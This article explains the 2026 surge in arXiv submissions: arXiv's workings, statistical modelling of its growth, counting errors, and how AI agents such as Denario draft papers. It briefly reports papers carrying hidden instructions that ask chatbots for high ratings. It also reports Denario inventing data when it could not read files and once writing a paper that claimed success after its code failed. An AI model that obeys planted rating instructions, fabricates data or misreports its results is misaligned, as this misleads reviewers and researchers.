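# The 2026 surge in arXiv submissions and the AI agents that write papers

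## What is arXiv, and how does a paper get onto it?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free website where researchers post scientific papers before, or without, peer review, the procedure in which a journal asks other specialists to judge a paper before accepting it. It holds more than three million articles in eight subject areas. Most are in computer science, mathematics or physics, and the rest are in economics, statistics, electrical engineering and the quantitative sides of biology and finance. Authors pay nothing to post and readers pay nothing to read. In October 2026 arXiv received 42,152 new papers, more than in any month before. The growth has coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can carry out a small research project and write it up with little human help. How much of the growth comes from those systems is still unsettled.

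Scientists call an unreviewed paper a preprint. Many authors also send the manuscript to a journal, but that can take months (*arXiv sets out on its own*, Physics Today, 2026). A preprint lets colleagues read and criticise the work in the meantime. It also records when the author claimed an idea and lets people read the work without a journal's paywall. Some results appear only as preprints, such as the proof that the mathematician Grigori Perelman posted on arXiv of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces.

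Papers posted quickly can turn out to be flawed. Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist who oversaw arXiv for Cornell University and now sits on its board, gives an example in *ArXiv Grows Up*, an interview by the science journalist Nicola Jones (2026). He recalls a preprint about room-temperature superconductivity that set off an immediate debate, and the handful of papers that quickly showed why it was flawed. He thinks science should work that way, but it bothers him that journalists and others cite a preprint as though someone had vetted it.

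### From envelopes to a server

Physicists exchanged preprints by mail long before they had a website for them. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, an astronomer and arXiv's scientific director, describes how the big institutes of the 1980s mailed each week's preprints to one another. Postage cost money, so they sent them only to their friends. Harvard might send one copy to Princeton, one to Berkeley, and none to other universities. As a graduate student, Sigurðsson waited in a hallway for a professor to finish with the preprints and throw them out.

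arXiv grew out of an email list among string theorists. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a young physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began emailing new manuscripts to colleagues as files in TeX, the typesetting language physicists and mathematicians use for formulas. The list grew unwieldy, and in 1991 Paul Ginsparg, a theorist then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote scripts to automate it. Physics Today credits Ginsparg with the idea, but Sigurðsson remembers someone else suggesting it to Ginsparg at a physics centre in Aspen, and says the scripts were written by the next day. A web version followed in 1993, and in 2001 Ginsparg took the service with him to Cornell.

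arXiv was then receiving about 3,000 submissions a month. Mathematicians, computer scientists and others have since joined the physicists in using it. It took about 31 years to reach two million articles and about four more to reach three million.

### One paper, step by step

Suppose a doctoral student has written her first paper, on how an AI system can plan a long sequence of actions. She first opens an account, since arXiv accepts papers only from registered authors and expects them to upload their own work. Uploading the paper makes her the submitter, even if she has five co-authors. Her paper is a submission, which on arXiv means a new paper rather than a new version of an old one.

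Next, the student needs an established arXiv author to endorse her, confirming that she may submit in her field. For years arXiv automatically endorsed most people at known universities and laboratories. Since 21 January 2026 first-time posters have needed a personal endorsement, as Nicola Jones (2026) reported in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*. The student gets a six-character code from arXiv and sends it to someone who qualifies as an endorser, most naturally her supervisor. An endorser typically needs between two and five papers in the area, posted between three months and five years ago, according to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*. The five-year limit excludes people who have left research, and the three-month minimum keeps newcomers from vouching for each other straight away.

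arXiv asks an endorser to know the student or look at her paper, and to refuse if she doesn't know the basic facts of the field. The endorser doesn't have to read the paper closely or check that the results are right.

She then picks a category. arXiv has more than 150, according to Research Information, each with a short code such as hep-th for theoretical high-energy physics. The code cs.AI stands for artificial intelligence, but arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* excludes machine learning, computer vision, robotics and language processing from it, and these have their own categories. A paper on planning belongs in cs.AI. If the student tested her method on robots, she can add the robotics category as a cross-list, and the paper will appear in both places. Adding up the totals for each category therefore counts a cross-listed paper more than once.

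The student uploads her files. arXiv prefers TeX source to a PDF and rejects PDFs made from TeX, so its software has to build the document. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, she sees which file the software chose as the main one, reads the log, and previews the result. Common reasons for failure are a figure in the wrong format or a file name whose capitalization doesn't match the TeX source. She then enters the title and abstract, grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper, and submits it.

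arXiv then runs automatic checks. Some cover form, such as whether a computer can read the text and whether the references display properly. Another compares the wording with papers already on arXiv. If several consecutive sentences match someone else's article, arXiv may attach a public note about the overlap, though it does not mean this as an accusation of plagiarism. Because this check looks for copied sentences, it is unlikely to flag new ones written by a program.

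If a paper raises a question at this stage, or later when a person looks at it, arXiv puts it "on hold", sometimes for several days. Otherwise it waits in the queue. arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time, Sunday to Thursday, and the cutoff is 14:00. If the student submits on a Tuesday morning, her paper can be public that evening; if she submits on a Friday afternoon, she waits until Monday. arXiv assigns the paper its permanent identifier, which begins with the year and month, only when it announces the paper. A paper submitted on Saturday 31 October 2026 would carry a November number, so counts by identifier can differ slightly from counts by submission date.

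If she later finds a mistake, she replaces the paper. The new version keeps the old identifier, and arXiv tells authors not to send a correction as a new submission. arXiv may mark a paper as withdrawn, but it considers removing one only when the submitter had no legal right to post it. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv staff had searched for hidden instructions asking chatbots for a high rating, and had found them in a handful of papers. They left the papers up. Most of the protection against bad papers therefore has to come before they are announced.

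### What a moderator looks at

A volunteer moderator looks at each paper between upload and announcement. Moderators are specialists with the highest degree in their field, and arXiv calls their work moderation to distinguish it from peer review. They check whether a submission is in the right category, has the form and tone of a scholarly paper, and would interest professionals in the field. They can move it to another category or decline it. Grounds for declining include plagiarism, invented data and a lack of original research, which rules out course projects and research proposals. Morrisett mentioned homework, the occasional cold-fusion paper, and authors who believe they have settled whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

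arXiv tells prospective recruits in *Volunteer Moderators* that a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes. If a moderator sees nothing wrong, they do nothing and the paper goes out. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, and that newcomers get a closer look. Moderators mostly glance at the title and abstract, and they often know the people involved.

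Moderators cannot check a proof, rerun an experiment or follow up the references in a minute, and arXiv does not ask them to. They also do not send comments to authors. Morrisett says arXiv will probably take a submission if it "looks and smells like a scientific paper".

That was a reasonable bet for most of arXiv's history. The early users were professional researchers, and arXiv "ran on reputational risk", in Sigurðsson's words, because people who posted bad work lost standing with the colleagues who read it. Writing something that looked like a paper also took skill and weeks of effort, so moderators could infer a good deal about the work from its appearance. They can infer less now. Morrisett said spot checks used to work even though programs for producing fake mathematics papers already existed, whereas today anyone can easily get a plausible paper from a chatbot. Sigurðsson also expects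 a mass of papers that are correct but that nobody cares about, which even a thorough check for errors would not stop.

### Language models, agents and the rule on AI

The chatbots Morrisett meant, ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it write prose and computer code, answer questions and work through problems.

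A paper-writing agent is a system of one or more LLMs that carries out several steps of research and drafts the paper with little human input. It might search the literature, choose a question, write and run the code for an experiment, and put the results into a TeX file ready for upload. A researcher who asks a chatbot to improve her English is using an LLM but not an agent, and the difference matters when counting "AI papers".

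arXiv forbids neither. Its policy permits authors to use AI as a tool in their research, as Kat Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reaffirmed on arXiv's blog when she announced the limit of two new submissions a month. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, just as they would report an instrument or a piece of software, because such tools can mislead as well as help and readers need to know about them. They may not name an AI system as an author. Everyone who signs the paper takes full responsibility for all of it, including any false reference or plagiarised passage that a machine put there.

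The policy does not limit how much of a paper a machine may write. On a plain reading, a paper drafted entirely by an agent can comply if it meets the usual standards and a person discloses the agent's role, signs the paper and takes responsibility for it. The weak point is disclosure, which arXiv leaves to the authors.

### The organisation behind the website

The volunteers are supported by a small staff, which Morrisett put at 27 people in May 2026. In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators and received 208,493 submissions, or about 85 a month per moderator. The same number of moderators would have had just over 200 each in October 2026. arXiv has probably recruited more since 2023 (it now speaks of "hundreds"), but it would have needed about 500 to keep the monthly load at 85 each.

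Requests for help seem to have risen faster than submissions. arXiv handled 30,000 support tickets in 2023, roughly one for every seven submissions. Boboris reported almost 9,000 tickets for 40,363 submissions in September 2026, or one for every four or five. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, the average submission now creates more work for staff than in 2023.

Running arXiv cost about $6.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $24 for each of the 284,000 articles added in 2025. Income fell $297,000 short of costs. *ArXiv, the pioneering preprint server, declares independence from Cornell* (Science, 2026) reports that Cornell helped to cover the gap and gave a further $819,000 in kind. The rest came from foundations, research grants and more than 270 member organisations, many of them universities and library consortia, which pay at most $10,000 a year each. None of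 this funding is tied to the number of papers. Submission is free, and Morrisett told Jones that he expected no user fees or advertisements.

On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit company. Morrisett, who heads Cornell Tech, the New York campus that housed arXiv, said people had discussed the idea for more than a decade, mainly because universities are not set up to run this kind of software service. He told Physics Today that universities are also not used to paying what good software engineers cost. At the time, arXiv's engineers were moving three million articles to the cloud and rewriting decades-old code. Cornell Tech had been covering arXiv's deficits and could no longer afford to, and some possible donors, especially in Europe and Asia, were uneasy about giving money to an American university without being sure it would reach arXiv. Morrisett told Science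 that the new funds would pay for the staff and technology that the growth demanded, and would help to deal with "AI slop", by which he meant mediocre or fraudulent papers written entirely by AI.

In September 2026, Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment committed $17.2 million to arXiv over three to five years, part of it for handling AI-generated content, according to an announcement on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). Spread evenly, that is $3.4 million to $5.7 million a year, or roughly half to 85 per cent of what arXiv spent in 2025, when it was receiving far fewer papers.

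## How many papers is arXiv receiving, and how unusual is that?

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October 2026, about 1,800 more than in September. In the table below, the September counts come from Boboris, the March 2026 count from Physics Today, and the October 2025 count from Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who has modelled arXiv's growth. The last column divides each month's papers by its number of weekdays, because researchers submit less at weekends.

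| Month | New submissions | Weekdays | Submissions per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 22 | 449 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 21 | 979 |
| October 2025 | 27,692 | 23 | 1,204 |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 | 22 | over 1,360 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 22 | 1,835 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 22 | 1,916 |

Submissions doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, growing by a little under 10 per cent a year on average. They almost doubled again in the next two years, growing by about 40 per cent a year. Submissions in October 2026 were 52 per cent higher than in October 2025.

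### The forecast of 300,000 papers

According to a forecast current in March 2026, arXiv would receive more than 300,000 papers that year. This was cautious, since reaching 300,000 required growth of less than 6 per cent from 284,000 in 2025. Growth had averaged roughly 9 per cent a year over the previous decade or so, and at that rate arXiv would have received about 310,000 papers in 2026 without any surge.

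arXiv passed its 2025 total in October 2026. Its monthly counts add up to 230,322 for January to August and 270,685 by the end of September. Contaldi noted that October's count stood at 31,672 on the 23rd, which puts the year's total at about 302,000 by that date. By the end of October it was 312,837, 10 per cent more than in all of 2025. If November and December bring 40,000 papers each, 2026 will end a little above 390,000. At 30,000 each, it would end near 373,000, almost a third more than 2025.

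The *spinout faq*, arXiv's page about leaving Cornell, gives an average of 24,000 papers a month. That figure fits 2025, but the average for the first ten months of 2026 was about 31,000.

### What to compare a month with

A record month is weak evidence of an unusual surge, because a series that grows by 9 per cent a year often sets records. Price (2018), in *Preprints*, reported arXiv's announcement of an earlier record, more than 12,000 papers in May 2018. arXiv said then that submissions usually peak in spring and again in autumn, though the exact month varies, so October is a likely month for a high count whatever else is happening. Monthly counts also depend on the number of weekdays, which ranges from 20 to 23.

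To judge a month, then, one needs an expected count that allows for growth, season and weekdays, and some idea of how far months normally stray from it. Contaldi built a model of this kind in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, using monthly counts from January 2010 onwards. (An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction, so the paper is itself an example of what it studies.) Slightly simplified, the model is:

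ln N = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + s(month) + w·ln(W / 21.75) + ε

N is the number of papers in a month and t is the time in years. The model uses the logarithm of N because it turns the curve of steady percentage growth into a straight line. The constant a sets the line's height and b sets its slope. A slope of 0.086 corresponds to growth of 9 per cent a year.

The next term allows the line's slope to change by an amount c at each date τ, called a knot. The term is zero before that date and then grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A positive c means that submissions started to grow faster at that date.

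The seasonal term s(month) is a fixed adjustment for each calendar month relative to January, which accounts for the spring and autumn peaks. W is the number of weekdays in the month, and 21.75 is its average. Contaldi estimated w at 0.87 for arXiv as a whole, so a month with 23 weekdays should bring about 4 per cent more papers than one with 22. October 2025 had 23 weekdays and October 2026 had 22, so the 52 per cent rise between them becomes about 58 per cent after adjusting for weekdays.

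Finally, ε is whatever the rest of the formula doesn't account for. Contaldi chose the other numbers to minimize the sum of the squared ε's, which is the standard method of least squares.

He first fitted the model without any knots to the years from 2010 to November 2022. Submissions grew by 9.0 per cent a year over that period, and a typical month landed within about 5 per cent of the line. He then extended the line to see how later months compared. In 2023 submissions were 2 to 5 per cent below it. By 2025 they were 9 to 12 per cent above it, and in January to September 2026 they were 28 to 34 per cent above it. (The ranges come from starting the fit in different years between 2005 and 2015.)

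arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, when the old trend would have given roughly 25,000. That is ten standard deviations above the trend, where one standard deviation is the usual scatter of about 5 per cent, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. But submissions had already been drifting above the trend before 2026, so the gap includes several years of faster growth as well as any change in the last year. Separating the two requires finding out when the growth rate changed.

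### Two changes in the growth rate

Adding a knot always improves the fit, just as a line with enough bends can pass through any set of points. Contaldi needed a way to tell a real change from a convenient bend, and used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + p·ln n

Here n is the number of months (201, from January 2010 to September 2026), RSS is the sum of the squared ε's, and p is the number of quantities that the fit has to estimate. A closer fit lowers the first term, while each added quantity raises the second by ln 201, or about 5.3 points. An extra quantity therefore has to reduce the squared error by at least 2.6 per cent to be worth including. The version with the lowest score is the best compromise between a close fit and few quantities. Statisticians commonly treat a difference of more than 10 points as very strong evidence for the better model.

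Contaldi's model started with two knots, or points where the growth rate can change, at April 2020 and April 2021. They account for the burst of papers during the pandemic and the fall that followed. Contaldi then tried adding a third knot at every possible month. It fit best around the turn of 2022 to 2023, where it lowered the model's score by 83 points. After that date submissions grew by about 16 per cent a year instead of 9.

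When Contaldi searched for two knots together, the score fell by a further 41 points. The first knot moved back to mid-2022, just as submissions were coming out of their post-pandemic dip and before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That timing counts against the conclusion one might have drawn from the single-knot result, that the chatbot set off the growth. The second knot was between December 2025 and February 2026.

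Contaldi has good reason to trust the second date more than the first. The change in 2022 may be partly a recovery from the dip, and the data cannot separate a recovery from a lasting change in growth. There is no dip near the later change. Leaving out the record month of September 2026 does not move the later date either, though it shrinks the improvement in the score to 20 points. Adding a third knot anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 makes the score worse by at least 4 points, so he found no sign of another change between the two.

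Neighbouring months tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line, so the 201 months contain less information than 201 independent measurements would. Correcting for this reduces the 41-point improvement to 25, and the 20-point improvement without September to 12, both still above 10. A more practical weakness is that the model has only seven to nine months of data after the second break, which is enough to show that growth sped up but not to predict the new long-run rate. October's full count, which came after the paper, was higher still.

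A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Contaldi compared the total for January to September of each year with the total for the same months of the year before, which removes seasonal effects without a model. Growth was 11.2 per cent in 2023, 18.2 per cent in 2024, 16.6 per cent in 2025 and 30.0 per cent in 2026. From 1997 to 2022, annual growth averaged 10.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points. Growth in 2024 and 2025 was high but within the normal range, while growth in 2026 was four standard deviations above the average.

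The size of the surge depends heavily on which period sets the trend. Excess over trend is the percentage by which submissions exceed what earlier growth would have predicted. Relative to the 9 per cent annual growth of 2010 to 2022, the excess for the first nine months of 2026 is about 30 per cent. Contaldi also fitted a line to January 2022 to November 2025, when submissions were growing by 15.3 per cent a year. Measured against that line, the excess from December 2025 to September 2026 averages 12 per cent.

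The larger figure measures how far arXiv submissions have departed from their long-run path. The smaller figure is a better guide to what changed in the past year, because its baseline includes the growth of 2022 to 2025, which came mainly from the expansion of AI research. But it averages ten months in which growth was picking up, so it understates how far submissions were above that baseline by the autumn. Contaldi links the second break to the AI agents released in late 2025, though the timing of a change in submission counts cannot establish its cause.

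### How a count can go wrong

In February 2026 a much more dramatic surge appeared in one corner of arXiv, and it was mostly an illusion. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who writes a blog about theoretical physics, had been wondering what would happen once AI agents could write papers as good as the average one in hep-th, the category for theoretical high-energy physics. He used arXiv's search page to count recent hep-th papers and found that they had nearly doubled. A reader, Jerry Ling, then pointed out that the search had sorted papers by the date of their latest version. Woit repeated it with the original dates and put a correction at the top of Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*. His two sets of numbers were:

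| hep-th papers | By date of latest version | By original date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 → December 2025 | 780 → 1,192 (+53%) | 815 → 855 (+5%) |
| 1 January to 1 February, 2025 → 2026 | 659 → 1,137 (+73%) | 544 → 617 (+13%) |
| 1 to 15 February, 2025 → 2026 | 333 → 581 (+74%) | 276 → 311 (+13%) |

The mistake is easy to make because arXiv's search page defaults to the date of the latest version. *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* explains that this search counts a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 as a paper from December 2025. Chang, who wrote it, had asked an AI coding agent to check Woit's figures, and it confirmed them within minutes because it had repeated the same search. He found the error only when he noticed the other date option and asked for the count again.

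If new papers had risen by only 5 to 13 per cent, the rest of the apparent surge had to consist of revisions, and an AI-generated analysis of the data suggested that authors were using AI tools to revise their papers more often. Fowlie (2026) doubted this and wrote a short simulation of a category that receives about 250 papers a month for five years. Authors revise each paper once, about six months after posting it, and the patterns of submission and revision stay the same throughout.

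He then sorted the papers by the date of their latest version. The last month contained roughly 500 papers, about 250 new ones that nobody had revised yet and about 250 older ones that authors had just revised. A month several years earlier contained only about 250, because authors had since revised that month's new papers, which moved them to later months. Sorted this way, the most recent month will always look about twice as busy as months from years ago. Anyone who repeated the search a year later would see the same surge in what was then the most recent month.

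So the supposed surge in revisions early in 2026 is not good evidence that authors were revising more, though they may have been. One reader of Woit's blog said that arXiv had begun to list revised hep-th papers with their full abstracts, which gives authors a reason to post revisions whether or not they use AI. Counting every revised version under its own date would show whether revisions increased.

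The corrected figures still showed an increase of about 13 per cent at the start of 2026, which Woit called a signal of two to three standard deviations. A monthly count of around 550 papers can easily move by 20 or 30 by chance, and the rise in January was 73. Woit expected the signal, if real, to be unmistakable by the end of the year.

In the summer, Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) recounted hep-th papers by their original dates, leaving out cross-lists. Over the previous three months, hep-th had received about a third more papers than in the same months of earlier years, and in August it received 49 per cent more than a year before. Contaldi, who includes cross-lists from other parts of physics but excludes papers also listed in computer science, found growth of 21.6 per cent for January to September. This is roughly consistent with modest growth early in the year and a steep rise in the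 summer.

Cross-lists can also inflate totals. In March 2026 the statistics section had 922 papers of its own and 475 cross-lists from other fields, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2026*, so its total rises to 1,397 if cross-lists are included.

For September 2026, Contaldi lists ten groups of subjects outside computer science, from mathematics to quantitative biology, and their counts add up to 22,559. There were 19,649 papers outside computer science that month, so double counting makes the sum about 15 per cent too high. Double counting has little effect on a growth rate as long as authors cross-list about as often as before. It matters more when someone adds up fields to get a total for arXiv or to work out a field's share of it.

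Press reports can also quote out-of-date figures. In the interview that Jones published on 16 May 2026, Morrisett said that arXiv had added 64,000 articles so far that year. Submissions averaged nearly 29,000 a month between January and August, so his figure covers little more than two months and probably dates from around early March. Treating it as the total to mid-May would give about 14,000 a month and make arXiv seem to be shrinking fast.

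arXiv's published submission counts, or at least its running total, also leave out papers that moderators declined. On 12 March 2026 its *Monthly Submissions* page gave a total of 2,980,812 submissions since 1991. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had imported from elsewhere gives 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles available on the site. If the total included declined papers, the sum would be higher. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented on Woit's first post that quick rejections usually rise when submissions do, so the public numbers show only part of the increase. If moderators turned away a larger share of papers in 2026 than in 2025, the number of papers that people tried to post grew by more than 30 per cent.

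## How does an AI agent write a paper for $4 in 30 minutes?

The $4 and 30-minute figures come from press coverage of Denario, an AI research assistant that a team from the Flatiron Institute in New York, the University of Cambridge, the Autonomous University of Barcelona and other institutions released in October 2025. Nuñez (2025), in *Meet Denario, the AI research assistant*, wrote on the technology news site VentureBeat that the system could produce a publication-ready paper in about 30 minutes for roughly $4. But Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, call its papers drafts and say the 30 minutes covers only one step, the analysis of a small dataset on a personal computer.

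Nuñez's article appeared on 3 November 2025, shortly before arXiv's growth sped up. At $4 each, it would cost about $169,000 to generate as many papers as arXiv received in October 2026, its record month, so price alone would not stop anyone from flooding the site. But the price of a run does not show how many people ran Denario or posted the results.

Denario consists of six modules that normally run one after another. Within a module, LLMs take on different roles. A short set of instructions can make the same model act as an author in one exchange and a critic in the next. Ordinary programs run code, search for papers and pass the text along. The modules exchange plain text files, so a person can read or rewrite one module's output before the next one starts, or write the file themselves and skip that module.

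| Module | What goes in | What comes out | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Description of the data or problem | A project idea | Supply their own idea |
| Literature | Description, idea | Report on whether the idea is new | Judge whether it really is new |
| Methods | Description, idea | Research plan | Write or edit the plan |
| Analysis | Description, idea, plan | Plots and written results | Set computing limits, or supply their own results |
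| Paper | Description, idea, plan, results, plots | Draft in TeX and PDF | Choose the journal style, add citations, repair errors |
| Review | Draft, and optionally the description | Referee report with a score | Revise the draft or throw it away |

### From a dataset to a plan

The user begins by describing where the data files are, what each column means, and which units the data uses. The quality of the paper depends heavily on this description. In one test, the researchers gave Denario data about a flowing fluid and implied that the fluid's starting conditions varied, when in fact its viscosity did. The finished paper repeated their mistake throughout.

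The description can also include instructions, such as a request for more plots or a limit on how many processors the system may use. When Denario could not read a file, it sometimes invented data and carried on, so the team now usually adds "Do not create dummy data".

Two agents, called "idea maker" and "idea hater", then work out an idea. By default, they run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The idea maker proposes five projects and the idea hater criticises them. The idea maker improves the best two, the idea hater criticises those, and the idea maker picks one and summarises it in a title and five sentences. This takes about four minutes and costs about $1. A faster version puts a single idea through a few rounds of criticism in about 15 seconds, and costs little or nothing with a cheap Google model.

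The literature module checks whether anyone has done the project before. One agent reads the idea and decides whether it is new. If the agent needs more information to decide, it writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and reads the titles and abstracts that come back. If it has found nothing relevant after a set number of rounds, it concludes that the idea is new, so a poor search can lead it to call an old idea new.

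Denario's later modules don't use that verdict. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues designed it this way so that a person would decide whether the idea was original. If nobody reads the report, Denario continues with the project even when its search has found an earlier paper on the same idea.

An agent writes a research plan of about 500 words, in the style of a senior researcher instructing an assistant. The careful version takes four minutes and costs about $0.50. The fast version takes 15 seconds and is free with a cheap model. With a stronger model, the fast version takes 90 seconds, costs about $0.10 and usually produces a much more detailed plan.

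### Writing and running the code

The analysis module passes the plan to Cmbagent, an open-source system that carries out research tasks with several agents. A planner splits the work into subtasks, usually three to eight, and assigns an agent to each. Another agent comments on this breakdown once. The team found that further rounds of comments often made the plans too complicated to work.

Most of the subtasks go to an "engineer", an agent that writes Python programs. Cmbagent runs each program on the user's computer and returns its output, including any error message. If the program crashes, the engineer tries again. If a missing software package caused the crash, an installer agent downloads the package first. The session ends after a set number of failures, and is limited to 500 messages in case the agents get stuck on a bug.

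The last subtask goes to a "researcher", which interprets the results in about 2,000 words. The researcher cannot open the data files and receives only the numbers that the engineer's programs printed on the screen, so the engineer has instructions to print everything that might matter. The agents that draft the paper work from the researcher's report and the plots, so any result that the report omits is left out of the paper.

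Each subtask costs about $0.30, so a plan with six subtasks costs roughly $2. Long plans are expensive partly because the agents have to reread a growing record of the session. For simple analyses of less than a gigabyte of data, the whole module typically takes about 30 minutes.

Cmbagent follows its plan to the end, even if an early result makes a later step pointless. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do research this way, and they want a future version to reconsider the rest of the plan after each step.

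### Drafting and review

To draft the paper, one agent chooses a title and writes the abstract. Others write the introduction, methods, results and conclusions in that order, each working from the sections before its own. An agent that can process images writes captions for the plots. Another inserts the plots into the results section in batches of seven, because the models tend to leave some out when they handle more at once. One more agent then rewrites the results so that the text refers to the figures.

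Denario can also send the text to Perplexity, an AI search service, which suggests arXiv papers to cite. This costs extra, and the team usually pays for it only after experts have read a draft and decided to keep it. The cheapest drafts may therefore have no references. The module saves four successive versions of the paper, so if a stray symbol stops the TeX from compiling, a person can go back to an earlier version and fix it.

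The review module sends an image of each page to an LLM, with instructions to look for flaws and score the paper from 0 to 9. The user can act on the LLM's report or pass it to another agent for revisions. If the user does neither, the process stops, and even a draft that scored 0 is a complete PDF that someone could upload.

### From 12 data files to a paper on asteroids

One of the team's example papers is about the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. Before running Denario, the researchers collected data on more than 35,000 asteroids from several catalogues and arranged them in 12 files, one for each property, such as diameter, distance from the Sun or spectral type (a description of the light an asteroid reflects, which gives clues to its composition). In the description they gave Denario, they listed the files and their units, asked for "an interesting project for a PhD thesis",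 and said 128 processors were available.

Denario chose to map how the size and composition of asteroids change across the belt. Its programs measured where asteroids are most concentrated and grouped related ones. Their predictions from the orbits alone had limited success. The resulting draft was titled *The Spatial Architecture of the Main Asteroid Belt*.

According to the draft, stony asteroids dominate the inner belt and carbon-rich ones the outer belt, and the groups match known asteroid families. Planetary scientists already knew about the change in composition as well. Average size also increases with distance from the Sun, which the draft correctly attributes to observational bias, since small asteroids are harder to see from far away. The researchers considered the paper a useful summary but noted that it described known structures and included no search for new ones.

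In this example, people did all of their work before the timed run began. They gathered the data, explained it and asked for a thesis-sized project. Denario then chose the question, did the calculations and wrote the text.

### What the $4 pays for

The $4 covers the fees that companies such as OpenAI and Google charge for using their models. Before drafting begins, the careful versions of the idea and the plan and a six-step analysis take almost 40 minutes and cost about $3.50, which leaves around 50 cents for drafting. With the fast versions, the same work takes just over 30 minutes and costs about $2. The $4 reported in the press is therefore closer to the careful versions, and the 30 minutes to the fast ones. Both figures are rough and come from 2025, when Denario ran on models that their makers have since replaced.

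The fees do not include the computer or the work of preparing the data. For a paper on simulated galaxies, the researchers ran two extra Cmbagent sessions to organise and describe the dataset. They found the first paper's methods too simple, so they ran most of the process again and asked for more sophisticated ones. This was still quick, as they estimated that a student might need weeks or months for a similar project.

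Paying a specialist to choose a paper's question can cost more than paying an AI agent to answer it. In a chemistry test, the team gave Denario a simulation of 30 copies of a peptide, a short chain of the building blocks of proteins, that gradually clump together. On the first attempt, they told it only which software to use, and it treated the 30 peptides as one large molecule. On the second, they added a description of the system and got a standard analysis. On the third, they suggested treating the clumps as networks and wrote out the questions they wanted answered, and Denario produced an analysis that was new to the field. Three runs would cost about $12 at the advertised price, which doesn't include the time of the specialists whose ideas made the results better.

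Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario* reports that the team had run the system from start to finish hundreds of times, and that about 10 per cent of the output raised an interesting question or finding. At $4 a run, each interesting draft costs about $40. An expert would also have to read about ten drafts to find it. If each took an hour, the reading would cost far more than the computing.

Reading the draft may not be enough, either. In another test, the researchers asked for the structures of cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped. The engineer's code failed repeatedly, but Denario still wrote a paper that claimed success and included plots as evidence. The researchers inspected the code and found that it lacked the crucial part, a program to solve the equations. The paper was vague about this part, but a reader with only the PDF could not have confirmed that it was missing. The team saw such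 an invented success only once. They also had an expert check an astrophysics paper by writing new code without looking at Denario's, and the results were very similar.

A researcher who wants a sound paper has to pay for all this work. Someone who only wants a longer list of publications can skip most of it, and for them $4 is a fair estimate of the cost. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues warned that careers built on publication counts could encourage people to produce low-quality papers in numbers that overwhelm journals and readers.

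### Other ways to automate a paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which follows much the same steps as Denario but specialises in research on AI. It proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses and plots the results, writes the paper, and reviews it. Experiments on AI models run on a computer, so the system can create its own data, while Denario usually starts from a dataset someone else collected.

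The system has two modes. In the focused mode, people start by providing a code template for a particular topic, and the system builds its experiments on it. In the open-ended mode, the system has no template and searches more widely for promising experiments. One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop.

Published prices for complete papers are scarce. In May 2026, AI Briefs' *$15 Per Paper, Healthcare Agents Cap at 28%* (2026), an unsigned digest of AI research, gave $15 as a feasible price for an automated paper. That is almost four times Denario's figure, but far less than a researcher earns in a day. The digest also advised readers to keep a person involved in finding new ideas and running serious experiments, and to delegate more structured steps, such as those based on retrieving information.

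More computing power may not remove the need for that person. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes ResearchArena, a test that takes AI agents through the stages from idea to review, and concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

Denario's makers have moved from single papers to mass production. In April 2026, *The Parallel Science Project* (Claude and Denario Core Team, 2026) described a system for running large numbers of AI scientists at once and publishing their papers in a separate archive. (Claude could not be listed as an author on arXiv.) Some of the AI scientists work under supervision and others on their own, and a monitoring program tracks the cost of each paper.

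The team reported the costs of three example papers. An AI-written review that accompanied Claude and Denario Core Team's paper the next day called the fees low but noted the lack of figures on how often runs failed or needed human help. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the cost of a usable paper from the cost of an average run.

By the autumn of 2026 a researcher did not need a specialised system to write a paper with AI. Andrew Wheeler, who writes a blog about crime analysis, had unused credits on a $20-a-month subscription to AI tools. *Adventures in using AI to write papers* (Wheeler, 2026) describes how he used them on papers he had long wanted to write, including one about the best path for searching an area for an object. He spent a day or less on each except a paper on crime, which took longer mainly because its statistical models ran for more than ten hours and then failed,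 until he had the AI switch to a faster model.

Wheeler's example shows why a price per paper can mislead. With a fixed subscription, the next paper costs nothing extra until the credits run out. His own time was worth more than what he paid for the subscription, and he already had the ideas.

### An afternoon with Claude Opus 5.5

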